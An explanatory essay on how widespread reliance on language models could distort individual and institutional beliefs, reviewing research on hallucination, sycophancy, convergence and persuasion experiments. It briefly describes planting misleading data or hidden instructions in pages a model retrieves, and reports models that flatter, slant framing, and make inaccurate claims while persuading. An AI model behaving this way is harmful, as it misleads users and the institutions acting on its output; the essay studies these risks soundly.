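# How widespread reliance on language models could distort collective belief and institutional decisions

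## What does it mean for language models to distort an institution's picture of reality?

A language model is a computer system that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot now answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports for individuals, companies, schools, law firms, hospitals and government departments. Most of these users consult one of a few models. Philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists have begun to ask how this affects shared knowledge. If a model's answers on a subject are wrong or consistently biased, the error could reach many people at once and, through them, affect official decisions. A contrary view is that a good common source makes collective belief more accurate.

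### How a model produces an answer

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of human writing, split into words and word fragments, until it predicts well which piece comes next. The model estimates the probability of each possible next piece given all the pieces before it, written P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). To write, the program draws one piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence is true. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) therefore call false statements ("hallucinations") endemic to these systems, though they accept that practical measures reduce them. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) traces these statements to flaws in the training text, next-word prediction, and the way the program picks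 among likely continuations. Some researchers Hila cites think no engineering can remove them entirely.

Training a model for good average performance also means accepting worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones, and the model's answer may give no sign that a question is one it handles poorly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* discusses this at length. The weakness probably matters more to institutions than to casual users. Staff at a benefits office, for example, can settle routine claims without help, so they are more likely to seek advice on unusual ones.

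After training a language model, developers tune it. They ask people to rate or compare its answers, fit a second model that predicts those ratings, and use the second model's scores to adjust the first. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often add synthetic examples built from written specifications of good behaviour, but that human ratings remain central. Ratings mostly capture what pleased someone at the time, so this method can reward agreement and flattery over accuracy. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy.

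Many products also search the web or an organisation's own files and give the model the results as it writes. This provides newer information and can give the reader sources to check, but it also makes the answer depend on the quality of the search results. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe how an outsider can exploit this dependence by planting misleading data in the collection the model searches or by hiding instructions in a page it will read. They add that how current models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque.

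The last element is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. Sharma and colleagues used one to find test questions likely to draw out answers that undermine a user's judgment. They ran candidate questions through Claude Haiku 4.5 with a system prompt that encouraged such answers, and kept the questions that produced the most of them.

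An error from any of these steps reaches the reader in the same polished prose as accurate content. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models present fabricated content as fact, in fluent and often confident language, so users come to mistake polish for reliability.

### From one person's beliefs to an institution's

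Sharma and colleagues offer the most usable definition of the harm to an individual. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A conversation with a model does harm to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions. They give the example of a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. A model might leave the resident believing that the site is degraded scrubland when it holds endangered species. It might push the resident to rank jobs above wildlife when the resident doesn't really hold that view. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates the resident's position. Reality distortion here means only the first kind of harm, in which a model's output makes a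 person's belief less accurate.

Whether a model's output makes a belief "less accurate" depends on what the belief is compared with. The natural baseline is what the person would have believed without the output. An answer that contains a mistake may still bring someone closer to the truth if they would otherwise have trusted a rumour, but the same answer may leave them further from it if they would otherwise have read the ecological survey. A model's error rate alone therefore cannot establish whether it distorts beliefs.

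Sharma and colleagues also distinguish the potential for distortion from distortion that has happened. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the patient's illness could mislead the patient, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does. Their scale for this potential runs from mild (the model leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected) through moderate (it validates a questionable belief or gives biased information) to severe (it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information). They found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million consumer conversations they analysed.

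Suppose the resident's question goes to the district council. An officer asks a model for a site description and pastes it into a briefing note, and the councillors vote based on the note. An organisation's equivalent of beliefs is the set of statements it acts on, such as files, briefings and risk scores. At this scale, reality distortion means that a model's output has made one of these statements, or a belief that many people share, less accurate. This extends the concept beyond what Sharma and colleagues measured. They studied individuals, one conversation at a time, and they list the wider, structural forms of disempowerment as future work.

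An institution's errors can also differ from those of its members. A council may act on a false description that nobody read closely enough to believe. It may also decide correctly after every officer has left a chat window with a wrong idea, because a statutory ecologist visits the site. We can therefore infer little about institutional error from rates of individual error unless we know how the institution reaches its decisions.

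The council's picture of its district was not faithful even before anyone used a model. Markets, elections and bureaucracies all work from what Farrell and colleagues call lossy representations, summaries that are useful because they leave out detail. Leaving out detail can also hide problems. In their example, central banks before 2008 reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Language models add another layer of summary. The question raised in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay is whether the new simplifications reinforce, reshape or replace the old ones. In some offices, the new ones could well be better.

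### Why deference is not distortion

Nobody can verify more than a small part of what they believe, so the officer's reliance on the model is not a fault in itself. Structural engineers trust equations that others derived, and commuters trust the engineers when they cross a bridge. Hila argues from such cases that knowledge at the scale of a society can only be justified collectively, with each person applying high standards within their field of competence and, elsewhere, monitoring whether sources deserve trust. Sharma and colleagues likewise count deference as a harm only if it leads to distorted beliefs, inauthentic judgments or misaligned actions. They treat lost skills the same way. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but carries a GPS receiver is no worse informed about where they are.

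Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance, the faulty kind of deference, as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, whether by accepting a wrong output or by unwisely handing over a decision. Overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. People can also make the opposite mistake. After watching an algorithm err, they sometimes ignore its later recommendations even when these are accurate, which makes their own beliefs less accurate. Banning models outright therefore does not, by itself, give an organisation an accurate picture of the world.

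### Fabrication, slant and convergence

The council's case can illustrate three kinds of distortion that writers on the subject often confuse. The first is fabrication, in which the model presents a false statement as fact, as it would if the briefing cited an ecological survey that no one carried out. The second is slant, which can occur even if every sentence in the briefing is true, for example if four paragraphs describe the jobs and half a sentence near the end mentions the endangered species. The third is convergence of views, which would occur if twenty neighbouring councils asked about twenty forests and received assessments that framed the question alike and weighed the same considerations in the same order.

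An officer who looks up a fabricated survey will find that it doesn't exist. Checking the facts in a biased briefing won't reveal the bias, because each fact is accurate. Someone would have to compare many briefings, or compare one with an independently written account. Sharma and colleagues rate biased information as less severe than fabricated information. That ranking seems right for a person talking to a chatbot, but it may be backwards for an institution with competent fact-checkers, who will catch fabrications but may miss bias.

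Convergence need not be an error, since people also converge when they all learn something true. It is a worry because people lose the alternative views that would help them notice a mistake. Marchal and colleagues expect convergence if most people rely on systems trained on overlapping data and optimised for similar objectives, but they also say that heavy personalisation could instead shut each user into a separate silo. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether models will homogenise or fragment a culture. They note that people had the same argument about markets and bureaucracies, with Max Weber fearing a deadening uniformity and John Stuart Mill hoping that trade would expose people to other ways of life.

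### Where the argument comes from

An early and influential version of this concern was limited to science. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) concluded that AI tools appeal to researchers because they promise to overcome human limits on productivity and objectivity. They warned of an illusion of understanding, in which people think they understand more about the world than they do. Such illusions hide the growth of scientific monocultures, where a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest and science becomes less innovative and more vulnerable to error. All of this can happen without a model stating anything false. In a Yale University release, *Doing more but learning less* (2024), Crockett said that "replacing diverse standpoints with AI tools will set back the clock" on efforts to bring more perspectives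 into science.

Hila's version goes further in the same direction, because it applies even if models are highly reliable. Hila argues that a model passes on conclusions people have already justified, without access to their reasons. If a population accepts correct answers and stops working through the reasons, it ends up with true beliefs it cannot defend or repair. Four threats follow: weaker norms of checking evidence, weaker incentives to learn, spreading ignorance, and errors passing through organisations that can no longer spot them. The premise that models lack access to reasons is open to dispute. Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that compare findings across sources, evaluate their own intermediate reasoning and backtrack when they find conflicts, which at least resembles what Hila says is missing. Hila also concedes that if the pool of reliable knowledge stagnates,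 people gain a new incentive to reason for themselves, which could correct the problem.

False belief plays only a small part in the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and a loss in one system spreads to the others, since economic power can be used to influence policy and opinion. Their scenario ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity, an existential catastrophe. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, observe that this could happen with or without much distortion of individual belief, so a population could lose control while seeing exactly what was happening.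 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. The narrower argument about distorted belief does not need that assumption, because a model no better than present ones can spread a mistake.

Farrell and colleagues take the most historical view of the group and are the least alarmed. They see models as part of the same line of technologies as print, markets and bureaucracies, and deny that they are becoming agents. Those earlier technologies all provoked justified fears of misinformation and homogenisation. Societies tempered them with editors, peer review, libel law and deposit insurance, but only after sustained effort by people inside and outside the industries concerned.

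Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, examine systems that act with little supervision. In one of their scenarios, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment presents a fictional story about a company's collapse as news, and other systems ingest the report and spread it further. They offer this as a possibility and cite no documented case. They give comparable space to benefits, such as automated fact-checking and help for a layperson facing a lawyer or a doctor. They cite Burton and colleagues (2024), among others, for the idea that AI could strengthen a group's collective intelligence by supporting its shared memory, bringing in different styles of reasoning and directing its attention to important signals.

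### The argument in five premises

These authors do not share one argument, but the part of their worry that concerns accuracy can be put as five premises:

1. Many people and organisations rely on model outputs when they form beliefs and make decisions.
2. The outputs change what those people believe.
3. Different users receive the same errors, because they consult the same model or models that behave alike.
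4. The checks inside institutions fail to remove the errors before someone acts on them.
5. The results feed back into the records, writing and preferences from which people and later models learn, and so become hard to correct.

When the members of a panel all copy the same language model, they share its errors, and a majority vote can no longer correct them. If five officers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in five, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time, and all five are wrong together about once in 3,000 cases. If all five instead copy a model that is also wrong one time in five, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Copying a model that is wrong only one time in fifty lowers the panel's error rate to 2 per cent, well below what the officers achieved by themselves. But whenever that model is wrong, all five officers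 are wrong too, and no one dissents to prompt a second look.

Heavy reliance, persuasive outputs, common sources and light checking do not by themselves produce distortion, because they would spread true beliefs as efficiently as false ones. The argument works only if the model is also less accurate than whatever it replaces on the questions at issue. That may be true for rare cases and contested subjects but not for ordinary factual questions, in which case a single verdict on language models and truth would be a mistake.

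The conclusions people draw also depend on different conditions. For a model to mislead a person, that person only has to rely on it and change their beliefs because of its outputs. For an organisation to make a bad decision based on a model's output, people there must rely on the model and the organisation's checks must fail. Nobody there has to change their mind, since a summary can determine a vote even if it goes unread. Neither conclusion depends on shared errors or feedback. For many organisations to go wrong in the same way at the same time, reliance must be widespread, errors must be shared and checks must fail. A false belief common to a whole population requires reliance, influence and shared errors, but no institutional check has to fail, because the belief can spread through private conversations that institutions had no chance to check.

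Only the gravest conclusion requires all five premises. This is lock-in, in which false beliefs become lastingly entrenched and new evidence no longer corrects them. Someone who gives each premise a four in five chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five hold at about one in three. The premises are surely not independent, and each is a matter of degree, so this figure is not a forecast, but it shows how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt that lock-in will happen. That doubt is no reason to dismiss the possibility that a particular council, hospital or court has already acted on a false picture, since this doesn't depend on all five premises.

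## How far do people and institutions already rely on model outputs?

The premise that many people and organisations rely on model outputs is the easiest of the five to find numbers for, but nearly all of those numbers measure use rather than reliance. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a limerick uses it without relying on it. A person relies on an output when they treat it as a reason for a belief or decision, and few surveys measure that.

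### The public

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). In December, OpenAI gave a similar figure and said more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't distinguish someone who typed a single question from someone who consults the model all day.

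OpenAI also says that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* explains that OpenAI counts every question that triggers a web search, even when several belong to one conversation, and hasn't disclosed where its Google figure comes from. The analytics firm Ahrefs estimated the ratio at about 12 per cent, based on data from mid-2025. The true ratio is uncertain, but people are clearly asking a chatbot many questions they once typed into a search engine.

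Independent surveys give a better idea of what people use chatbots for. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults, and 49 per cent said they use chatbots, compared with 33 per cent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts daily users at 24 per cent of adults. The most common use was searching for information, which 42 per cent of all adults do with chatbots, or about six in seven chatbot users. One in five adults gets medical advice from a chatbot, and 38 per cent of employed adults use one for work.

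Counting chatbot users alone understates how many people read what models write. In the same survey, 60 per cent of adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another 10 per cent weren't sure whether they had. Since only 49 per cent use chatbots, at least 11 per cent of adults read these summaries without using a chatbot. Search engines added the summaries to a service these people already used, so they read model outputs without having chosen to consult a model.

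News is a smaller part of the picture. The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveys news audiences in dozens of countries each year, and in Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) the share who get news from a chatbot each week is 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette notes that the figure did not rise in the UK or the US. (Some American voters did take questions about the 2026 midterm elections to chatbots, as McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR.)

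People who get news from chatbots also tend to follow a lot of other news. Weekly use of chatbots for news is 18 per cent among the most intensive news consumers and 7 per cent among those who look at the news once a day. For now, the typical person who hears about an event from a chatbot has probably also seen another account of it, which makes them less likely to keep believing a false answer. That protection would weaken if people who follow little other news began getting it from chatbots.

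### Companies

The US Census Bureau runs the most careful count of business AI use, asking a rotating sample of firms every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, compiles the results. The share of firms answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026 and 25.0 per cent by 1 November. Before the last of these surveys, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order, so the newest figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

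An earlier change of wording mattered far more. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Among firms with 250 or more employees, about 12 per cent said yes to the narrow question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the broad one by February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Most of that jump presumably came from the wording, since few technologies more than double their reach among large companies in five months. The broad question also covers more than language models. Its examples include machine learning and voice recognition, so a retailer that forecasts demand with older statistical software counts as an AI user even if nobody there has used a language model.

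If a quarter of firms use AI, those firms can employ much more than a quarter of workers. A U.S. Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weights each firm by its number of employees, which raises the share using AI last winter from 18 to 32 per cent. Willison calculates that the average rate of AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had passed 40 per cent by October 2026. In the spring, the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported rates of about 40 per cent in the information sector, 34 per cent in finance and insurance, and 14 per cent in retail.

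Even 32 per cent looks low compared with what individuals report. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the business figure of about 18 per cent with a November 2025 survey of individuals, in which about 41 per cent reported using generative AI for work. If both sets of answers are roughly right, some of these people work for firms that told the Census Bureau they don't use AI. The size of this group is unknown because the surveys cover different populations. It matters for institutions, though, because a manager who doesn't know that staff consult a model has no reason to check what they copy from it.

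Much higher adoption figures mostly come from unusual samples. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. Its chart appears to use data from Ramp, a business payment-card provider whose customers are unlikely to be typical. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of respondents use AI in a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's own training programme. The Census Bureau's figure is the better estimate for the whole economy.

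### Governments, courts, police and newsrooms

Evidence on public bodies is older and patchier. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot for three months. Participants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). That estimate doesn't show whether they checked Copilot's output. UNESCO surveyed judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal staff in 96 countries and announced in 2024 that 44 per cent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work. Only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. People with an interest in AI were probably more willing to answer.

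Legislators and police also use language models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that members of the British Parliament have delivered model-written speeches. Axon, which supplies body cameras to American police, has since 2024 sold Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft report. Prosecutors and courts act on police reports, while a speech may lead to no action, so the same amount of model use implies more reliance in policing than in parliament.

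Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025) surveyed 1,004 British journalists in the second half of 2024 for *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* and found that 56 per cent used AI for work at least once a week. Transcription, translation and grammar checking were among the most common tasks. A journalist who has a model transcribe an interview relies on it for a record of what the source said, but may notice a wrong word because they were in the room.

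### Estimating how much text models write

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Researchers can also look for traces of models in documents. Judging whether a particular document came from a model is error-prone, but researchers can estimate the share of model-written text in a large collection without identifying individual pieces.

The method treats the collection as a mixture. Let H(w) be the chance that a human-written sentence of a given kind contains the word w. Researchers estimate it from documents that predate ChatGPT. Let M(w) be the same chance for sentences that a model writes, which they estimate by having a model produce comparable documents. If a model wrote a share α of the sentences in a new collection, the word should turn up in a proportion

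P(w) = (1 − α)H(w) + αM(w)

of them. A program tries values of α between 0 and 1, calculates for each one how probable the observed text would be, and keeps the value that makes it most probable.

Take the word "delve", with invented numbers. Suppose people use it in 1 sentence in 1,000 and a model uses it in 20 in 1,000. In 10,000 sentences from new press releases, it turns up in 48, a rate of 0.0048. With a single word, the best-fitting α is the one that reproduces the observed rate exactly:

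0.001(1 − α) + 0.020α = 0.0048, so α = 0.0038 / 0.019 = 0.20.

A model wrote an estimated fifth of the sentences, or 2,000. Only about 40 of those would contain "delve", as would eight sentences written by people, so the word's presence or absence proves little about any one sentence. A few more or fewer occurrences by chance would change the estimated share, α, by several percentage points, so researchers use many words and very large collections of text.

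Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* to documents from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated that by the end of that period language models produced up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases, about 18 per cent in consumers' complaints about financial companies and nearly 14 per cent in United Nations press releases. The shares rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then seemed to level off in 2024.

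Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used a related method that needs no sample of model-written text. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, they examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and compared how often each word appeared in 2024 with the frequency predicted from the years before ChatGPT. If a group of marker words appears in 20 per cent of abstracts when the earlier trend predicts 8 per cent, at least 12 per cent must have been written or edited with a model. The true share is probably higher, because many model-edited abstracts will contain none of the marker words. They concluded that at least 13.5 per cent of abstracts in 2024 had been processed with a language model, with up to 40 per cent in some groups of papers. This figure is a minimum, whereas Liang and colleagues' figures are best guesses that could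 be too high or too low.

Later measurements mostly come from commercial detectors that classify each document separately, so they don't directly extend the earlier series. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran one such detector on 186,000 articles, and it flagged about 9 per cent of those published in the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly model-written. A similar analysis, cited by Abdulhai and colleagues, classified 21 per cent of peer reviews at a major machine-learning conference as model-written. Model-written text is therefore common in several kinds of professional writing, but these results don't show whether its share kept growing after 2024.

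### What the estimates miss

The levelling-off that Liang and colleagues saw may not be real, as they acknowledge. Developers change how their models write, and users learn to delete words that reveal they used a model. If a newer model in the press-release example used "delve" in only 10 sentences per 1,000 while the researchers still assumed 20, the true share behind those 48 occurrences would be about 42 per cent, not the 20 per cent they would estimate.

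Changes in human vocabulary can push the estimate the other way. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work suggesting that people have begun to pick up models' phrases, even in speech. If human writers in the example now used "delve" twice as often as before, the true share would be about 16 per cent. The error grows with time because the human baseline comes from ageing documents, and researchers can no longer be sure of finding new text that no model has influenced.

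The estimates also count a light edit the same as a full draft if both leave the same words behind, but even a light edit can change what a text says. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three current models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021, along with an expert's comments. The models altered the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. The grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and said the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". Light editing therefore deserves some of the weight it gets in the estimates, though it involves much less reliance on a model than asking it what to think.

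### From use to reliance

The share of text written by models is a poor measure of how much people rely on them. A customer whose bank has charged her twice may ask a model to write her complaint, but she relies on it only for the wording, because she learned about the double charge from her bank statement. A manager may ask a model which of two suppliers to choose, take its advice and write the memo himself. He relies on the model heavily, but even a perfect estimate of the model-written share of his memo would be zero.

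In the Reuters Institute's survey data, 44 per cent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, against 17 per cent of non-users. People who trust a source are more likely to use it, so the gap doesn't show that using chatbots creates trust. More than half of users did not say they trust news from chatbots. About a third of those who use chatbots for news have asked one to judge whether a news source is reliable. This kind of reliance is unusually consequential because these people are delegating the job of checking sources.

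Roughly two in five people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the source. This estimate comes from a survey in which 4 per cent of all respondents said they did so, in countries where 9 per cent used chatbots for news. People tend to overstate such habits, and those who don't click through may be content with the summary or may not care enough about the story to form a belief. The share of people who rely substantially on a chatbot for news can reasonably be put between the 1 per cent who call it their main source and the 10 per cent who use one for news each week.

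People given access to a model vary in how much they use it, so the number of licences an office buys doesn't show how much its staff rely on the model. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model however they liked. Twelve of the 55 declined to have it generate their essay at all. The researchers classed 28 people as light users, who had the model write less than 40 per cent of the text, and the other 27 as heavy users.

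The Goldman Sachs survey comes closest to separating companies' reliance on AI from their use of it. Although 86 per cent of the owners use AI, only 15 per cent have fully integrated it into their core operations, and many others are still experimenting or use it for selected tasks. Among owners who use AI, the share applying it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing copy fell. Errors in financial work can do more harm than errors in marketing copy, because a wrong cash-flow forecast can lead a firm to take on a loan it can't repay. About 74 per cent of the owners who use AI have no formal policy on how employees may use it, so many of them probably couldn't say which of their firm's decisions already depend on a model's output.

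## Do model outputs change what people believe?

A manager who follows a model's advice about two suppliers may have picked the same one without it, so researchers can't tell from usage figures whether an output changed someone's mind. Instead, they run experiments to estimate what people would have thought without the model. They randomly assign people to use a model or do something else, ask both groups the same question afterwards, and treat the difference between the average answers as the model's effect.

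Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide that gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person:

d = (average with the model − average without it) / standard deviation

A d of 0.2 is a small effect by convention. If you draw one person at random from each group, the one who used the model will lean further in the model's direction about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the model had no effect.

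Most of these experiments measure opinions, such as whether strikes are acceptable. Such opinions aren't accurate or inaccurate in the way that beliefs about which species live in a forest are. A shift in opinion therefore shows that model outputs influence people, but not that their factual beliefs became less accurate. That depends on whether the claims they picked up were true.

### Influence that nobody asked for

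In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For about half of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and for the rest, that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effect was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

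Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting suggestions to finish sooner. Few noticed the bias. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

One of the researchers, Mor Naaman of Cornell University, later worked with colleagues on a study of more divisive topics, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, some alone and some with deliberately biased suggestions from an AI assistant. Those who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who didn't, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.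 Opinions shifted toward the assistant's position whether it leaned left, on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, or right, on fracking and voting rights for felons.

Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that even people who used none of the suggested text moved towards the assistant's view. Laziness can't explain this shift, and differences between the people who ignored the suggestions and those who used them probably can't either. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so a group that accepted none should contain many opponents and end up further from the assistant's view. The researchers also told participants, before or after the task, that the assistant was biased, but this made no difference to the shift in their attitudes.

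UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the suggestions also had more influence than similar ones shown as static text, so the arguments themselves can't be the whole explanation. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a mechanism that might explain the rest. People writing alone search their memory for things to say. With an assistant, they instead judge and elaborate on what it has just suggested, and may never think of the considerations they would have remembered on their own. That would fit the 2023 data, in which people's writing leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually as the arguments accumulated.

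Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are limited because they deliberately chose a strongly biased assistant to find out what such a tool could do. Ordinary writing assistants don't normally have secret instructions to argue against social media. There is less evidence on whether a model influences people when nobody has told it to take a side.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with 1,912 Americans. Each participant read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, written either with its default framing or with instructions to take a liberal or conservative viewpoint. All the summaries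 were factually accurate. Participants then gave opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Participants who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and those who read the default summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of d = 0.14. The deliberately liberal summaries moved opinion twice as far (d = 0.28), and the conservative ones moved it about as far as the default summaries did, but in the opposite direction. The 0.1-point difference between the Wikipedia and default groups equals 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift in the *Science Advances* experiments equals about 12 points on that scale.

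The default result matters most for everyday use, but it is also the least certain. The effect was statistically significant across the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and further analysis gave moderate support to there being no effect within these groups. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since a small real effect can be missed when a sample is divided, but they leave room for doubt. The experiment covered only two events, though Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to many similar ones.

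A difference from Wikipedia also doesn't show which text described the history better. In related experiments, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read AI-written summaries of history scored higher on knowledge tests than people who read Wikipedia articles or blog posts by experts. A reader could therefore come away from a summary knowing more facts and leaning slightly further to one side, and a fact-checker would notice only the gain in knowledge.

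### Models told to persuade

Chatbots have a much larger effect when someone instructs them to argue a case. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, their agreement shifted by 9.4 points in the average condition and by 11.8 points with the most persuasive version of GPT-4o. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model.

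A model's size and personal information about its target added little to its power to persuade, contrary to what many people expect. Training with ten times as much computing power went with a gain of about 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the person's views and background added less than half a point on average. The developer's work after the main training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

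Hackenburg and colleagues also tuned models for persuasion. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, which suggests that persuasive chatbots won't remain limited to the largest companies.

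Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective instruction, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

The models' claims became less accurate as their number grew. Across all the experiments, the researchers' checks rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. In the conditions that combined everything that helped persuasion, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. Listeners in those conditions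 therefore heard six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about fifteen accurate claims instead of five, so it isn't obvious which listeners ended up better informed.

The inaccuracies seem to have been a by-product of this approach, not the reason it worked. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This is mildly reassuring because a developer could in principle make a model persuasive without the errors. It also means that an audience's reaction gives the developer no reason to remove them.

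In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. This is the closest these experiments come to showing reality distortion in the strict sense, although feeling informed by a false claim isn't quite the same as believing it.

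The 2026 experiments were mainly designed to compare models with skilled people. The models shifted opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models also shifted opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

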